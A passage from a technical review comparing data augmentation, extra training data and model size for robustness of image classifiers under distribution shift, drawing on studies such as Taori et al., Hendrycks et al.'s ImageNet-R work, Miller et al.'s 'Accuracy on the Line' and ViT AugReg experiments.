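| B5 | 83.1 | 83.6 | 60.3 | 62.3 |

AutoAugment raises B1's clean accuracy by about four fifths as much as moving up to B2 does, and raises its accuracy on corrupted images by more than that move does. For B4, it gives only about a third of the clean-accuracy gain from moving up one size, and three quarters of the gain on corrupted images. In this family, augmentation can therefore replace roughly one step in model size, and less than that in the larger networks. The comparison is rough because the larger EfficientNets also take higher-resolution images. AutoAugment adds no compute at inference, whereas moving to a larger network does.

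Whether augmentation or more training data looks better can also depend on the test. The largest EfficientNet trained with AdvProp and AutoAugment, using only ImageNet-1k, has a clean accuracy of 85.4 per cent, the same as the largest of the original Instagram models. The EfficientNet is 6.3 points more accurate on corrupted images, but the Instagram model has higher effective robustness on ImageNetV2, at 1.3 points against 0.5. The two models have different architectures, so the survey cannot show how much of either lead comes from the training images.

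### Why the line exists

A straight line through 78 models on a handful of tests could be peculiar to ImageNet. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) looked for the same pattern on other datasets, using more than 3,000 trained models and 100,000 evaluations. They found lines with an R² above 0.98 on two re-creations of the CIFAR-10 test set, on CINIC-10 and on satellite images from later years. Nearest-neighbour classifiers and logistic regression, both much older than deep networks, fell on the same lines.

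Changing a network's size, regularisation or training time moved it only along the line. Varying the amount of training data from 1 to 80 per cent of CIFAR-10 had the same effect, which repeats Taori and colleagues' result on a second dataset.

Miller and colleagues offer a simple model of how such lines could arise. Suppose there are two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, and the inputs of each class form a round Gaussian cloud centred on yμ, with standard deviation σ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights θ predicts the sign of θ·x. Its accuracy is

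acc₁ = Φ(θ·μ ÷ σ‖θ‖),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Now let the shift move the centre to αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction, and multiply the spread by γ. Substituting these into the formula gives

Φ⁻¹(acc₂) = (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(acc₁) + β(θ·Δ) ÷ γσ‖θ‖.

The first term is a straight line with slope α/γ, the same for every classifier. Φ⁻¹, called the probit, stretches the scale near 100 per cent much as the logit does. The second term depends on how closely the classifier's weights align with the shift. In a space with many dimensions, two unrelated directions are almost always nearly perpendicular, so this term is tiny.

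A classifier can therefore leave the line only if its weights are related to the shift. Miller and colleagues note that pretraining data can provide such weights if the data contain information about Δ. An augmentation that imitates the shift should do the same, but random photographs from the original source should not. The model is too simple to prove anything about deep networks, but it fits the survey's results well.

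It also helps explain a case in which the line fails. When Miller and colleagues added ordinary Gaussian noise to the CIFAR-10 test images, R² was only 0.44. Ordinary noise is equally strong in every direction, whereas photographs vary much more in some directions than in others, so the noise changes the shape of the cloud as well as its size. With noise that varied in the same way as the photographs, R² rose to 0.93. In the theoretical version, ridge regression makes a linear classifier more robust to ordinary noise. Training a linear model on noisy inputs amounts to ridge regression, so augmentation with noise should lift a network above the line here.

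The correlation between clean and shifted accuracy was weakest on Camelyon17, a set of tissue images in which the classifier has to detect tumours in samples from a new hospital. Networks with 95 per cent clean accuracy scored anywhere from 50 per cent, which is chance, to 95 per cent on the new hospital's samples. Strong augmentation greatly reduced this variation but did not eliminate it. Pretraining on ImageNet did not strengthen the correlation. An effective robustness score has no firm baseline when clean accuracy predicts shifted accuracy so poorly.

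The slope can even be negative, meaning that more accurate models do worse under a shift. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data together with nuisance features, which carry no useful information about the label, can be enough to cause this. They also proved a lower bound on the out-of-distribution error of a linear classifier under these conditions. Enlarging a model to raise its clean accuracy could then make it less reliable.

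### Models with different training sets

Effective robustness has another problem when used to compare augmentation with extra data. The line predicts accuracy on a shifted test set from accuracy on the ImageNet test set, but both test sets are shifted for a network trained on web images rather than ImageNet.

Suppose a network not trained on ImageNet scores 70 per cent on ImageNet and 62 on ImageNetV2. The line that Recht and colleagues fitted predicts 57.5 on ImageNetV2, so the network appears to have 4.5 points of effective robustness. But it never learned the patterns in how ImageNet's collectors chose images, so it didn't have the advantage on ImageNet that other networks lose on ImageNetV2. Part of the 4.5 points may reflect unfamiliarity with ImageNet rather than resistance to distribution shifts.

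Miller and colleagues found evidence of this on CIFAR-10. They tested networks trained on ImageNet on CIFAR-10 images without further training, restricting the predictions to the relevant classes. Nothing in this training favored the original CIFAR-10 test set over its re-creation, and the networks' accuracies on the two were closer than the usual line predicts. After fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, networks pretrained on ImageNet were more accurate on both test sets, but their accuracies again followed the line. The networks that weren't fine-tuned still lost some accuracy on the re-creation, so it is probably also a little harder.

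On photographs from wildlife cameras, however, pretrained networks followed a different line from those trained from scratch, even after fine-tuning. Miller and colleagues guess that ImageNet's varied viewpoints helped with new camera positions. On satellite images, which are all taken from directly above, pretraining raised accuracy, but the networks stayed on the same line as those trained from scratch.

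Effective robustness is therefore safest to compare between models with the same training set, as in studies of augmentation or model size. For models trained on different data, plain accuracy on each shifted test set is easier to interpret, although it depends on both robustness and general accuracy.

### ImageNet-D

The natural tests in the 2020 survey might have been unrepresentative, so a newer benchmark is a useful check. For *ImageNet-D*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2024) used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make pictures of household objects with unusual backgrounds, textures and materials, such as a bench in a swimming pool. They kept pictures that four existing networks all misclassified and had people check that the object was still recognisable. The benchmark has 4,835 images in 113 classes. The images are synthetic, but they do not contain the low-level damage of ImageNet-C.

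Zhang and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 with four augmentations, including adversarial noise training, which learns the noise that most confuses the network and adds it to the training images:

| ResNet-50 trained with | Clean accuracy | mCE on ImageNet-C (lower is better) | ImageNet-D accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special augmentation | 65.8 | 81.7 | 10.2 |
| Style transfer | 63.4 | 78.5 | 8.8 |
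| AugMix | 66.9 | 74.7 | 8.8 |
| Adversarial noise | 66.0 | 76.7 | 10.1 |
| DeepAugment | 66.5 | 70.3 | 9.4 |

(The clean scores are about ten points below ResNet-50's usual one, presumably because they cover only the benchmark's 113 classes.)

Every augmentation lowered the corruption error, but none raised accuracy on ImageNet-D. The failure of style transfer is the most surprising, since some of the images differ from ordinary photographs in texture, which style transfer also changes.

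Larger ResNets did better, with scores rising from 8.3 per cent for ResNet-18 to 14.4 per cent for ResNet-152. But size did not help in every family. Among vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, ViT-L/16 scored 9.3 per cent and the smaller ViT-B/16 scored 12.0 per cent. Pretraining on the larger ImageNet collection improved the newer network ConvNeXt on all three kinds of image, most of all on unusual backgrounds.

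These results agree with the 2020 survey, but they are weaker evidence because of how Zhang and colleagues chose the images. One of the four filtering networks was a ResNet-50, so the benchmark is harder for networks that make the same mistakes as that one. This lowers the scores of all five networks in the table and may favour models that merely make different mistakes. The gaps are also small, with AugMix's loss of 1.5 points equal to about 70 images.

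Larger systems score much higher. LLaVa-1.5, which combines an image network with a language model, scored 72 per cent when choosing between the correct class and one wrong class, where guessing would score about 50. CLIP, which learns from images and their captions, scored about 22 per cent when choosing from the full list, in the versions that Zhang and colleagues had not used as filters.

### Data and model size in newer networks

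*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) compared 36 networks with between 20 million and 2.9 billion parameters, trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images.

The word "adversarial" is misleading here, because none of the tests uses small pixel changes chosen to fool a particular network. The six groups of "attacks" are random changes to colour, contrast and brightness; two kinds of semi-transparent geometric mask; manipulations using objects from the COCO image collection; ImageNet-C; and ImageNet-R. Most are synthetic shifts, but ImageNet-R is a natural one.

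The score is the attack success rate: of the images that a network first classified correctly, the percentage that it gets wrong after the change. Where there are no unaltered originals, as with ImageNet-R's paintings, Zimmerli and colleagues estimated it as

(accuracy on ordinary images − accuracy on shifted images) ÷ accuracy on ordinary images.

On tests where they could compare the two, this estimate was about three points too low. They averaged the rate within each group and then across the six groups.

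Fitted separately, a tenfold increase in training images went with a fall of 3.16 points in the attack success rate, and a tenfold increase in parameters with a fall of 13.39 points. But larger networks usually have larger training sets, and the correlation between the two was 0.59. When the team fitted both together, the slopes became

−0.46 points for ten times the images and −12.53 points for ten times the parameters.

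Almost all of the apparent benefit of data disappeared once the fit allowed for model size.

This may not contradict the 2020 survey, in which extra data was the only intervention that helped on several natural shifts, because the two scores measure different things. Attack success rate does not subtract the accuracy under shift that clean accuracy predicts, and it tends to fall as a network becomes more accurate. By the estimate above, two networks exactly on the ImageNetV2 line, with 60 and 80 per cent clean accuracy, would have rates of 23 and 14 per cent, although neither has any effective robustness. A larger network can therefore have a much lower attack success rate just because its clean accuracy is higher.

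Some networks also fall far from the fit. DINOv2-G, a network with 1.1 billion parameters that learned without labels from 142 million selected images, had the lowest rate, 10.3 per cent, where the formula for model size alone predicts about 20. SwinV2-L, with a sixth as many parameters and 14 million training images, reached 16.8 per cent where the formula predicts 30. Two SigLIP networks almost matched DINOv2 but had about 155 times as much data. Zimmerli and colleagues attribute such differences to architecture, training method and data quality. Their formula has no variable for augmentation, so the slopes include any effect of larger networks having been trained with different augmentation.

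Among CLIP networks with the same architecture, those trained on more images almost always had lower rates. The joint slope of −0.46 therefore does not prove that extra images are nearly useless.

Zimmerli and colleagues tested augmentation separately by fine-tuning a ResNet-50 for three epochs with a geometric mask over half of the training images. They then tested it on a different mask layout in the same colours, at up to twice the opacity. The fine-tuned model came about as close to human accuracy as DINOv2-B, which has more than three times as many parameters and over a hundred times as much training data. In further tests with other ResNet-50s, fine-tuning also protected against masks of new shapes and sizes, but not against new colours.

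## Controlled comparisons on shifted ImageNet test sets

Two finished models usually differ in several ways, so it is hard to know which difference affected the results. Retraining one network with a single change avoids most of this problem. In the paper that introduced DeepAugment and ImageNet-R, Hendrycks and colleagues compared four changes, mostly to ResNet-50: more pretraining images, a larger network, augmentation, and self-attention modules. Self-attention modules are small additions that help a network relate distant parts of an image.

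In "The Many Faces of Robustness", Hendrycks et al. suspected that researchers disagreed about robustness partly because existing test sets mixed changes of time, camera and place. So besides ImageNet-R, they built three test sets with more specific changes: blurred photographs, shopfronts from different years and countries, and clothes photographed in different ways.

### Artistic renditions

The main results are error rates on ImageNet-R and on ordinary ImageNet photographs from the same 200 classes:

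| Network | Clean error | ImageNet-R error |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 7.9 | 63.9 |
| ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet-21k | 7.0 | 62.8 |
| ResNet-50, speckle noise | 8.1 | 62.1 |
| ResNet-50, AugMix | 7.1 | 58.9 |
| ResNet-152 | 6.8 | 58.7 |
| ResNet-50, style transfer | 8.9 | 58.5 |
| ResNet-50, DeepAugment | 7.5 | 57.8 |
| ResNet-50, DeepAugment and AugMix | 8.0 | 53.2 |
| ResNet-50, adversarial training | 25.1 | 68.6 |

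DeepAugment and AugMix together cut ResNet-50's error by 10.7 percentage points. Replacing ResNet-50 (25.5 million parameters) with ResNet-152 (60 million) cut it by 5.2 points, and training on ten times as many labelled images cut it by 1.1. AugMix, style transfer and DeepAugment, each used alone, cut the error by about as much as the larger network did.

This is the best evidence that augmentation helps on a natural shift. Augmentation barely changed the error on ordinary photographs (7.9 to 8.0 per cent), so almost all of the network's gain on renditions counts towards both relative and effective robustness.

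The kind of augmentation matters. Speckle noise, which multiplies each pixel by a random number near 1, helped by only 1.8 points. The more successful augmentations change texture more, and a photograph of a lion differs most in texture from a cartoon or embroidery of one. Hendrycks and colleagues take this as support for Geirhos's view that networks rely too much on texture.

A larger network still helped when augmentation was used. ResNeXt-101, which has 88 million parameters, had an error of 57.5 per cent without the two augmentations and 47.9 per cent with them. The augmentations removed about a sixth of the errors in both networks, so an engineer who can run the larger network should probably use them too. The team never added DeepAugment to a pretrained network, so there is no matching experiment for training data.

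Adversarial training gives the smallest gap between the two error rates, 43.5 points compared with 56.0 for the plain ResNet-50. As with the video frames, the gap is small only because accuracy on the easier test is low.

The weak result for ImageNet-21k should be read with some caution too, because at least one of the pretrained networks came from Google's BiT project and may have differed in training recipe as well as data. Still, Taori and colleagues also found that several ResNets trained on ImageNet-21k had little or no effective robustness on ImageNet-R.

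### Blur, corruption and difficult photographs

For a natural counterpart to ImageNet-C's blurs, Hendrycks and colleagues searched the photo site Flickr for ImageNet class names together with the word "blurry". They kept 1,000 photographs in 100 classes. This table sets the results beside those on ImageNet-C and ImageNet-A:

| Network | mCE on ImageNet-C (lower is better) | Error on real blurry photographs | Accuracy on ImageNet-A |
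|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7 | 58.7 | 2.2 |
| ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet-21k | 65.8 | 54.8 | 11.4 |
| ResNet-50, AugMix | 65.3 | 54.4 | 3.8 |
| ResNet-50, DeepAugment | 60.4 | 54.2 | 3.5 |
| ResNet-50, DeepAugment and AugMix | 53.6 | 51.7 | 3.9 |
| ResNet-152 | 69.3 | 54.3 | 6.1 |

On synthetic corruptions, AugMix helps about as much as ten times the labelled images, and the two augmentations together help far more than either the extra images or the extra layers. In a separate set of runs with different code, even going from ResNet-50 to ResNet-500 lowered the mCE by only 12.1 points, about half the reduction from the two augmentations.

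Results on the real blurry photographs partly support those on the synthetic test. Every change in the table that lowered the mCE also lowered the error on real blur, and the two augmentations together gave the lowest error on both. However, the combination cut the average error on ImageNet-C's four blurs by 20 points, from 65 to 45 per cent, but the error on the real photographs by only 7. AugMix, DeepAugment, ResNet-152 and the pretrained network finished within 0.6 points of one another on the real photographs, a difference of six images. With only 1,000 images, the sampling error on each score is about 1.6 points, so the test can't reliably rank these four.

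The ranking is different on ImageNet-A, where pretraining added 9.2 points, moving to ResNet-152 added 3.9, and augmentation added less than two. ResNet-50's own score is artificially low because the images were selected from those that ResNet-50s misclassified. But ResNeXt-101, which was not used for the filtering, gained only 1.3 points from DeepAugment and AugMix, because distorting textures does little to address what makes these photographs hard.

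### Shopfronts and clothes

The other two new test sets have their own training images, so a network has to learn a new task before it is tested on a shift. For one of them, Hendrycks and colleagues used Google Street View images of shopfronts, which the network sorts into 20 kinds of business, such as bakeries, banks and pharmacies. The 200,000 training images were taken in the United States, Canada and Mexico in 2019 with a new camera system. Each shifted test set changes either the camera, the year or the country.

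Changing the camera or the year raised ResNet-50's error by at most 1.4 points. Moving to France doubled it:

| Training | Error on ordinary test | Error in France |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 27.2 | 56.7 |
| Speckle noise | 28.5 | 57.4 |
| Style transfer | 29.9 | 59.3 |
| DeepAugment | 30.5 | 59.1 |
| AugMix | 26.6 | 55.4 |

AugMix helped slightly. The other three augmentations made the network less accurate both in France and in the country where the training images were taken, even though two of them, DeepAugment and style transfer, had done well on renditions. Hendrycks and colleagues point to differences in French architecture and shop design, which none of these augmentations can produce. That explains why the three did not help in France, but not why they did harm. Perhaps the texture and colour of a shopfront are useful clues to the type of business.

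The team could keep each version of the Street View data for just 30 days, so they tested only augmentations. The French result therefore shows a weakness of augmentation, but not that a larger network or more pretraining images would have done better.

The clothing test covers data augmentation, model size and training data. The network classifies every type of garment in a photograph. It was trained on 48,000 pictures with moderate occlusion, a medium-sized garment, no zoom and a view from the side or back. Eight test sets each change one of these conditions. The score is mean average precision, which rises as the network ranks photographs containing a garment above those without it. A perfect score is 100.

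| Network | Ordinary test | Mean of the eight shifts | Clothes not being worn |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 77.6 | 55.1 | 50.5 |
| ResNet-50, DeepAugment | 79.7 | 56.3 | 54.6 |
| ResNet-50, AugMix | 80.4 | 57.3 | 57.3 |
| ResNet-152 | 80.0 | 57.1 | 57.7 |
| ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet-21k | 80.8 | 58.3 | 63.0 |

AugMix and the larger network are level here, and pretraining is slightly ahead. About half of pretraining's advantage over the plain ResNet-50 comes from the last column, where the clothes are not on a person. A network trained only on worn clothes has not seen such images, and the much broader ImageNet-21k may supply some. Extra images should therefore help more with this kind of shift than transformations of existing images.

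Style transfer raised the score on heavily occluded clothes from 41.2 to 43.2. Random Erasure raised it only to 42.6, even though it imitates occlusion by blanking out rectangles in the training images. This result does not fit the idea that augmentation helps by imitating the shift.

Accuracy dropped by 22 to 23.5 points from the ordinary test to the shifted test for every method, so most of the gains on the shifted test came with equal gains on the ordinary test.

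### A thousand times more labelled data

The paper's best-known claim is in its abstract, which reports that the new method "outperforms models pretrained with 1000× more labeled data". Hendrycks and colleagues kept the sentence in the 2021 conference version. The comparison is with a network pretrained on about a billion Instagram images, and the supplementary tables show what it rests on:

| ResNeXt-101 | Clean error | mCE on ImageNet-C (lower is better) | ImageNet-R error | ImageNet-A accuracy |
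|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on ImageNet-1k | 20.7 | 66.7 | 57.5 | 10.2 |
| With DeepAugment and AugMix | 20.1 | 44.5 | 47.9 | 11.5 |
| With Instagram pretraining | 17.8 | 51.7 | 24.2 | 45.4 |

All three rows use the same ResNeXt-101 architecture, so architecture doesn't explain the differences between them. Augmentation does better by 7.2 points on ImageNet-C but worse on the other three measures, with wide gaps on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A. The claim therefore holds for synthetic corruptions but not for robustness in general.

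Even on ImageNet-C, nearly nine tenths of the augmented network's advantage comes from the seven kinds of noise and blur. It makes fewer mistakes than the Instagram network on 13 of the 15 corruptions, but more on fog and brightness changes. Its advantage also depends on the larger architecture, since a ResNet-50 with both augmentations has an mCE of 53.6, slightly worse than the Instagram network's 51.7.

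Hendrycks and colleagues discount the Instagram result on ImageNet-R because Instagram contains renditions. Their text also misstates the improvement as 37.5 per cent. The error fell from 57.5 to 24.2 per cent, a reduction of 33.3 points, or 58 per cent of the errors, though this mistake does not affect their argument. ImageNet-A is a more serious problem for them. It consists of ordinary photographs, so Instagram drawings are unlikely to explain a lead of 34 points there.

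The comparison also lacks information on training compute, since the paper doesn't report the number of epochs or total compute for the augmented networks. DeepAugment triples the training set, so the augmented network may have trained for up to three times as long as the plain one. Instagram pretraining surely took much more compute than either, which makes the augmented network's better result on ImageNet-C more impressive in practical terms, but the ratio can't be calculated from the paper.

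Other experiments in the appendix suggest that longer training is not the main cause of DeepAugment's gain. ResNet-50's error on ImageNet-R was 58.5 per cent with one distorted copy of the training set, made with the autoencoder, and 57.8 per cent with two copies. A variant called Noise2Net stores no copies and instead passes each batch through a small network with new random weights during training. Its error was 57.6 per cent. An epoch of Noise2Net has the ordinary number of images, though running the second network takes extra compute, and the paper does not report the number of epochs.

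### The dispute over synthetic and natural shifts

Taori and colleagues had posted an early version of their survey in late 2019, with results on ImageNetV2 and one set of video frames. They concluded that robustness to synthetic shifts is a poor predictor of robustness to natural ones. Hendrycks and colleagues replied that augmentation helps on both ImageNet-R and the blurry photographs, which they counted as natural shifts. They called this "clear evidence against" the idea that such interventions cannot help with natural shifts.

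Taori and colleagues replied by adding ImageNet-R and the DeepAugment networks to their survey, and they confirmed the result. With DeepAugment and AugMix, ResNet-50 had an effective robustness of 10.2 points on ImageNet-R, close to the 11.2 they found for ResNeXt-101. On ImageNet-C, its effective robustness was 14.2 points, slightly more than the 13.3 of a ResNet-50 trained on four of that benchmark's corruptions. But DeepAugment gave no effective robustness on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet. On ImageNet-R, the best networks trained on extra data reached 29.1 points.

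In an appendix, they also compared effective robustness on corrupted images with that on ImageNet-R. The correlation was a weak 0.35 across the networks they compared, but 0.76 among those with a robustness intervention other than adversarial training. For that group, which includes the augmented networks, a synthetic test was a good guide to one natural shift. This is a substantial point in favour of Hendrycks and colleagues, with whom they otherwise disagree.

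The two teams almost entirely agree on the measurements but disagree about what they refute. The ImageNet-R results refute the claim that augmentation never helps on natural shifts. The published survey makes a weaker claim, that current interventions give little or no consistent improvement on real data, and the results on French shopfronts and clothes support it. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves conclude that no method they tested helped on every shift.

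Much of the disagreement comes from treating "natural" as one category. ImageNet-R and the shopfront images are both natural, but augmentation helps only on the first. The word describes where the images came from, while the success of an augmentation seems to depend more on what changed in them. Blur from an algorithm resembles blur from a moving camera, and style transfer gives a photograph some of the features of a painting. But a French pharmacy differs from an American one in ways that neither noise nor style transfer can imitate.

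The choice of measure also explains part of the disagreement. In their summary table, Hendrycks and colleagues give larger models a plus on ImageNet-R and a minus on the clothing test. ResNet-152 beat ResNet-50 under shift on both, by 5.2 points of error on ImageNet-R and 2.0 points of precision on clothing. They gave the minus because the clothing gain was no larger than the gain on the ordinary test. Taori and colleagues would apply the same reasoning to ImageNet-R, using effective robustness, which is how far a model's accuracy under shift exceeds what its clean accuracy predicts. ResNet-152 is one of the ordinary networks to which they fit their trend line, so its effective robustness on ImageNet-R should be small. Larger size therefore improved accuracy under shift on both tests but probably didn't improve effective robustness on either.

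Whether extra data helped with the clothing photographs also depends on whether the measure is the shifted score or the drop from the ordinary score. Pretraining raised the shifted score by 3.2 points, more than anything else the team tried, so the pretrained network would be the better choice for sorting photographs of clothes. But it raised the ordinary score by the same amount, so it had no effect on the drop.

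Djolonga and colleagues tested 39 models on the older test sets and removed the part of each score that ImageNet accuracy predicts. The remaining variation had only about one statistically significant dimension, meaning that models that did unexpectedly well on one test tended to do so on others. This seems to conflict with the idea of many separate kinds of robustness. But the study did not include ImageNet-R, and none of its models had trained with DeepAugment or style transfer, so it could not have detected the split between texture and other shifts that Hendrycks and colleagues found.

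### Varying images, training steps and model size

Hendrycks and colleagues had one ImageNet-21k result per test, from networks whose pretraining they mostly did not control. Djolonga and colleagues varied the pretraining itself. They trained a network for every combination of five dataset sizes, from 1.28 million to 13 million images, and five schedules, from about 112,000 to 1.12 million steps. They did this for a ResNet-50 and for ResNet-101x3, which is twice as deep and three times as wide, with about nine times as many weights in most layers. They repeated the grid with images from JFT, then fine-tuned every network on ImageNet-1k and tested it on six shifted sets, including ImageNet-A, ImageNet-C and ObjectNet.

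Training ResNet-101x3 on the largest dataset with the longest schedule, rather than on the smallest dataset with the shortest schedule, cut OOD error rates by a relative 20 to 30 per cent. A 25 per cent cut, for example, would lower an error rate of 60 per cent to 45 per cent. The gains were smallest on the YouTube video frames.

At 1,024 images per training step, the first network made about 90 passes over 1.28 million images, and the second made about 88 passes over 13 million. The number of different images and the training compute both rose tenfold, while the number of passes stayed almost the same.

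The rest of the grid shows that more compute alone would not have produced this improvement. Networks trained on ImageNet-21k were less accurate after 1.12 million steps than after 457,000, unless they had all 13 million images. On the smallest subset, the longer schedule meant nearly 900 passes over the data, and the network probably overfitted. With JFT, the longer schedule often helped even on 1 million or 5 million images. Djolonga and colleagues do not explain why the two datasets differ in this way.

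Replacing ResNet-50 with ResNet-101x3 cut errors by 5 to 20 per cent, and the benefit generally grew with more images and longer training. But on the smaller ImageNet-21k subsets, long training could make the larger network worse than the small one. Size and data are hard to rank separately because a large network needs enough images before its size helps. The larger network also uses much more compute at every step, which the comparison does not correct for.

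Djolonga and colleagues report that scale improved OOD accuracy "disproportionately" compared with ordinary ImageNet accuracy. This does not necessarily show effective robustness. On ImageNet-A, for example, Taori and colleagues found that among ordinary models more accurate than ResNet-50, each extra point of clean accuracy goes with at least eight points on the shifted test. A network can therefore improve far more on ImageNet-A than on ImageNet while staying exactly on the trend for ordinary models.

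The sweep did not vary augmentation. Every pretraining run used random crops and flips, and every fine-tuning run used light mixup. Stronger augmentation should help most in the long runs on small datasets, where the networks overfitted. Training on ten times more images might have had a smaller advantage over a network trained with RandAugment or DeepAugment, but these runs did not test that.

Two of the team's other experiments do bear on augmentation. In the first, they made 611,608 test images by pasting 614 cut-out objects onto 867 backgrounds and varying each object's position, size and angle. Networks pretrained on more images were more evenly accurate across positions, sizes and angles, and the larger network benefited more. Among object sizes, the improvement was greatest for small objects, which covered 10 to 20 per cent of the picture. Crops and rotations are meant to teach a network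 to ignore these same changes, so extra images and parameters provided some of the robustness expected from augmentation, even though every network had already trained with random crops.

In the second experiment, the team briefly fine-tuned trained networks without the augmentation that randomly changes crop size and shape, using the fixed central crop that the networks would receive at test time. On ObjectNet this could help even when the resolution stayed the same, and combining it with a higher resolution often gave substantial gains on both ObjectNet and ImageNet-A. Correcting the mismatch in object size that random crops create takes very little effort compared with collecting 12 million more images.

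Test resolution also affects comparisons between networks. If one team tests its model at the training resolution and another adjusts the resolution first, part of the difference on ObjectNet will come from that choice, whatever the augmentation or model size. The best resolution varied between tests. On ImageNet-C it was usually the training resolution, because the benchmark's images are already cropped to 224 pixels and enlarging them adds no information. Djolonga and colleagues acknowledge that an engineer could not pick the best resolution in advance for an unknown shift.

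### Comparisons since 2024

Later studies have tightened some of these controls, usually by holding one factor constant. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* compares 48 ResNet-50s that differ only in how they were trained, many of them in the augmentation used. The study excludes even small changes to the architecture, such as a different activation function (the non-linear step between layers), because these can alter performance drastically. This makes it a cleaner test of augmentation than the 2020 survey, but because every network is the same size, it cannot show how many extra parameters would match the effect of an augmentation.

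*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) is a much broader study, comparing 326 publicly available models on accuracy and several other measures of quality. To study one design choice, it keeps only the networks that exist in every version under comparison, for example with and without adversarial training. This removes the worst problem of the older surveys, in which the augmented models and the large models often had different architectures. But other people trained the networks, so two versions of one network may also differ in training length or other settings that nobody recorded for the comparison.

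Zimmerli and colleagues likewise used 36 existing networks without retraining them, and ran their augmentation experiment only on ResNet-50s. No study using these test sets appears to have retrained small and large networks on small and large datasets, each with and without strong augmentation and with equal compute. The closest are the 2020 ResNet-50 and ResNeXt-101 results, which test augmentation in combination with model size but not with dataset size. These results also predate vision transformers, which now make up much of the field and depend more on augmentation when there are few training images.

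## Controlled comparisons on clean accuracy and compute

A convolutional network such as ResNet applies the same small filters across the whole image, so it treats an object in one corner much like the same object in another. A vision transformer has to learn this from examples, so it overfits more easily, and engineers usually either pretrain it on a very large dataset or augment its training data heavily. *How to train your ViT?* (Steiner, Kolesnikov and colleagues, 2021) tested how far augmentation can replace the extra images. It varied augmentation, dataset size, model size and training length in one set of experiments, and mostly measured clean accuracy.

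### Ten times the images

The transformers came in four sizes, Ti, S, B and L, with 5.8, 22.2, 86 and 307 million parameters. The team tried 28 combinations of settings: seven strengths of augmentation, from none to strong RandAugment with mixup; either no regularisation or dropout with stochastic depth, which skips randomly chosen layers during training; and two strengths of weight decay, which pulls the parameters towards zero. They call augmentation and regularisation together "AugReg". Even the runs without AugReg used random crops and flips.

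They trained on ImageNet-1k for 300 epochs and on ImageNet-21k, which is about ten times larger, for either 30 or 300. Training for 300 epochs on ImageNet-1k takes about the same compute as 30 epochs on ImageNet-21k, because both come to nearly 400 million image presentations. Training for 300 epochs on ImageNet-21k takes ten times as much.

After pretraining, the team fine-tuned the networks on ImageNet-1k. The table gives clean accuracy at a resolution of 384 pixels, using the settings that had done best in pretraining:

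| Network | ImageNet-1k, 300 epochs | ImageNet-21k, 30 epochs | ImageNet-21k, 300 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ti/16 | 74.6 | 74.2 | 78.2 |
| S/16 | 80.7 | 80.2 | 83.7 |
| B/16 | 81.6 | 83.5 | 85.5 |
| L/16 | 77.2 | 84.5 | 85.6 |

(The 16 is the width in pixels of the patches into which the network cuts the image.)

The paper's main finding is that training on ImageNet-1k with well-chosen AugReg gives about the same accuracy as training on ten times as many images without it. The table supports this for the two smaller networks, which were about half a point more accurate with ImageNet-1k and AugReg than with the larger dataset alone. B was 1.8 points less accurate and L was 7.3 points less accurate, which put L behind S. None of the 28 AugReg settings made up for the smaller dataset when training L, which has 307 million parameters.

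Steiner and colleagues found that better AugReg (augmentation and regularization) reduced the number of training images needed to reach a given accuracy, but took roughly as much compute as using more data.

Every kind of AugReg helped on ImageNet-1k. In the 30-epoch runs on ImageNet-21k, every kind hurt all but the largest networks, so the best short runs of the smaller networks presumably used none. With ten times the compute, AugReg helped more of the networks but still hurt the smaller ones. AugReg probably hurt in the short runs because a network that sees each image only 30 times has little chance to memorise it, and a small network already has trouble fitting the images without augmentation making them harder.

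The ten-times figure combines the effects of augmentation and regularisation. When Steiner and colleagues compared the best scores with and without dropout and stochastic depth, regularisation almost always hurt on ImageNet-21k. Augmentation helped in many more cases. They therefore recommend trying augmentation first, but they do not report how much data it can replace on its own.

Steiner and colleagues also report that networks trained for 300 epochs on ImageNet-21k with AugReg matched or beat published results for the same networks pretrained on JFT-300M, which has about 25 times as many images. B/16 scored 85.5 per cent, compared with 84.2 for the JFT version, and B/32 scored 83.6, compared with 80.7. But the JFT networks were trained without AugReg, and the researchers expect that AugReg and longer training might improve them too.

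The largest network, L/16, scored 85.6 per cent against 87.1 with JFT, and matched the JFT result only when the team used ImageNetV2 to choose which pretrained copy to fine-tune. They had been choosing with images held back from the ImageNet-1k training set, but ImageNet-21k contains those images, and large networks had memorised them. ImageNetV2 was the study's only shifted test set and served mainly to make this choice, so the ten-times figure applies to clean accuracy. It does not show that AugReg protects against distribution shift as well as ten times the data does.

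Steiner and colleagues also tested transfer by fine-tuning their networks on 19 tasks in three groups, including classifying satellite images and judging distances. At equal compute, networks pretrained on ImageNet-21k did clearly better in all three groups than those pretrained on ImageNet-1k, although the two had looked much closer on ImageNet itself. Steiner and colleagues advise choosing the network pretrained on more images when two are equally accurate on ImageNet.

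Augmentation was an even worse substitute on small datasets. With about 3,000 photographs of cats and dogs, a network trained from scratch never came close to the accuracy of a fine-tuned one, however long it was trained. With about 30,000 satellite images, training from scratch came close only after an extensive search and with a hundred times more compute.

The study also shows why parameter count is a poor measure of compute. B/32 has about 15 times as many parameters as Ti/16, but it processed slightly more images per second because it cuts each image into larger and therefore fewer patches. It was also more than five points more accurate after the long ImageNet-21k run.

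### Recipe, architecture and model size

A new architecture usually arrives with a new training recipe, meaning the augmentation, regularisation, schedule and other settings used to train it. Bello, Fedus and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting ResNets*, separated the two by improving an old network, ResNet-200, one step at a time:

| Step | Change | Clean accuracy after it |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-200, 90 epochs | | 79.0 |
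| Smoother learning-rate schedule | +0.3 | 79.3 |
| 350 epochs | −0.5 | 78.8 |
| Averaging the weights over training | +0.3 | 79.1 |
| Label smoothing | +1.3 | 80.4 |
| Stochastic depth | +0.2 | 80.6 |
| RandAugment | +0.4 | 81.0 |
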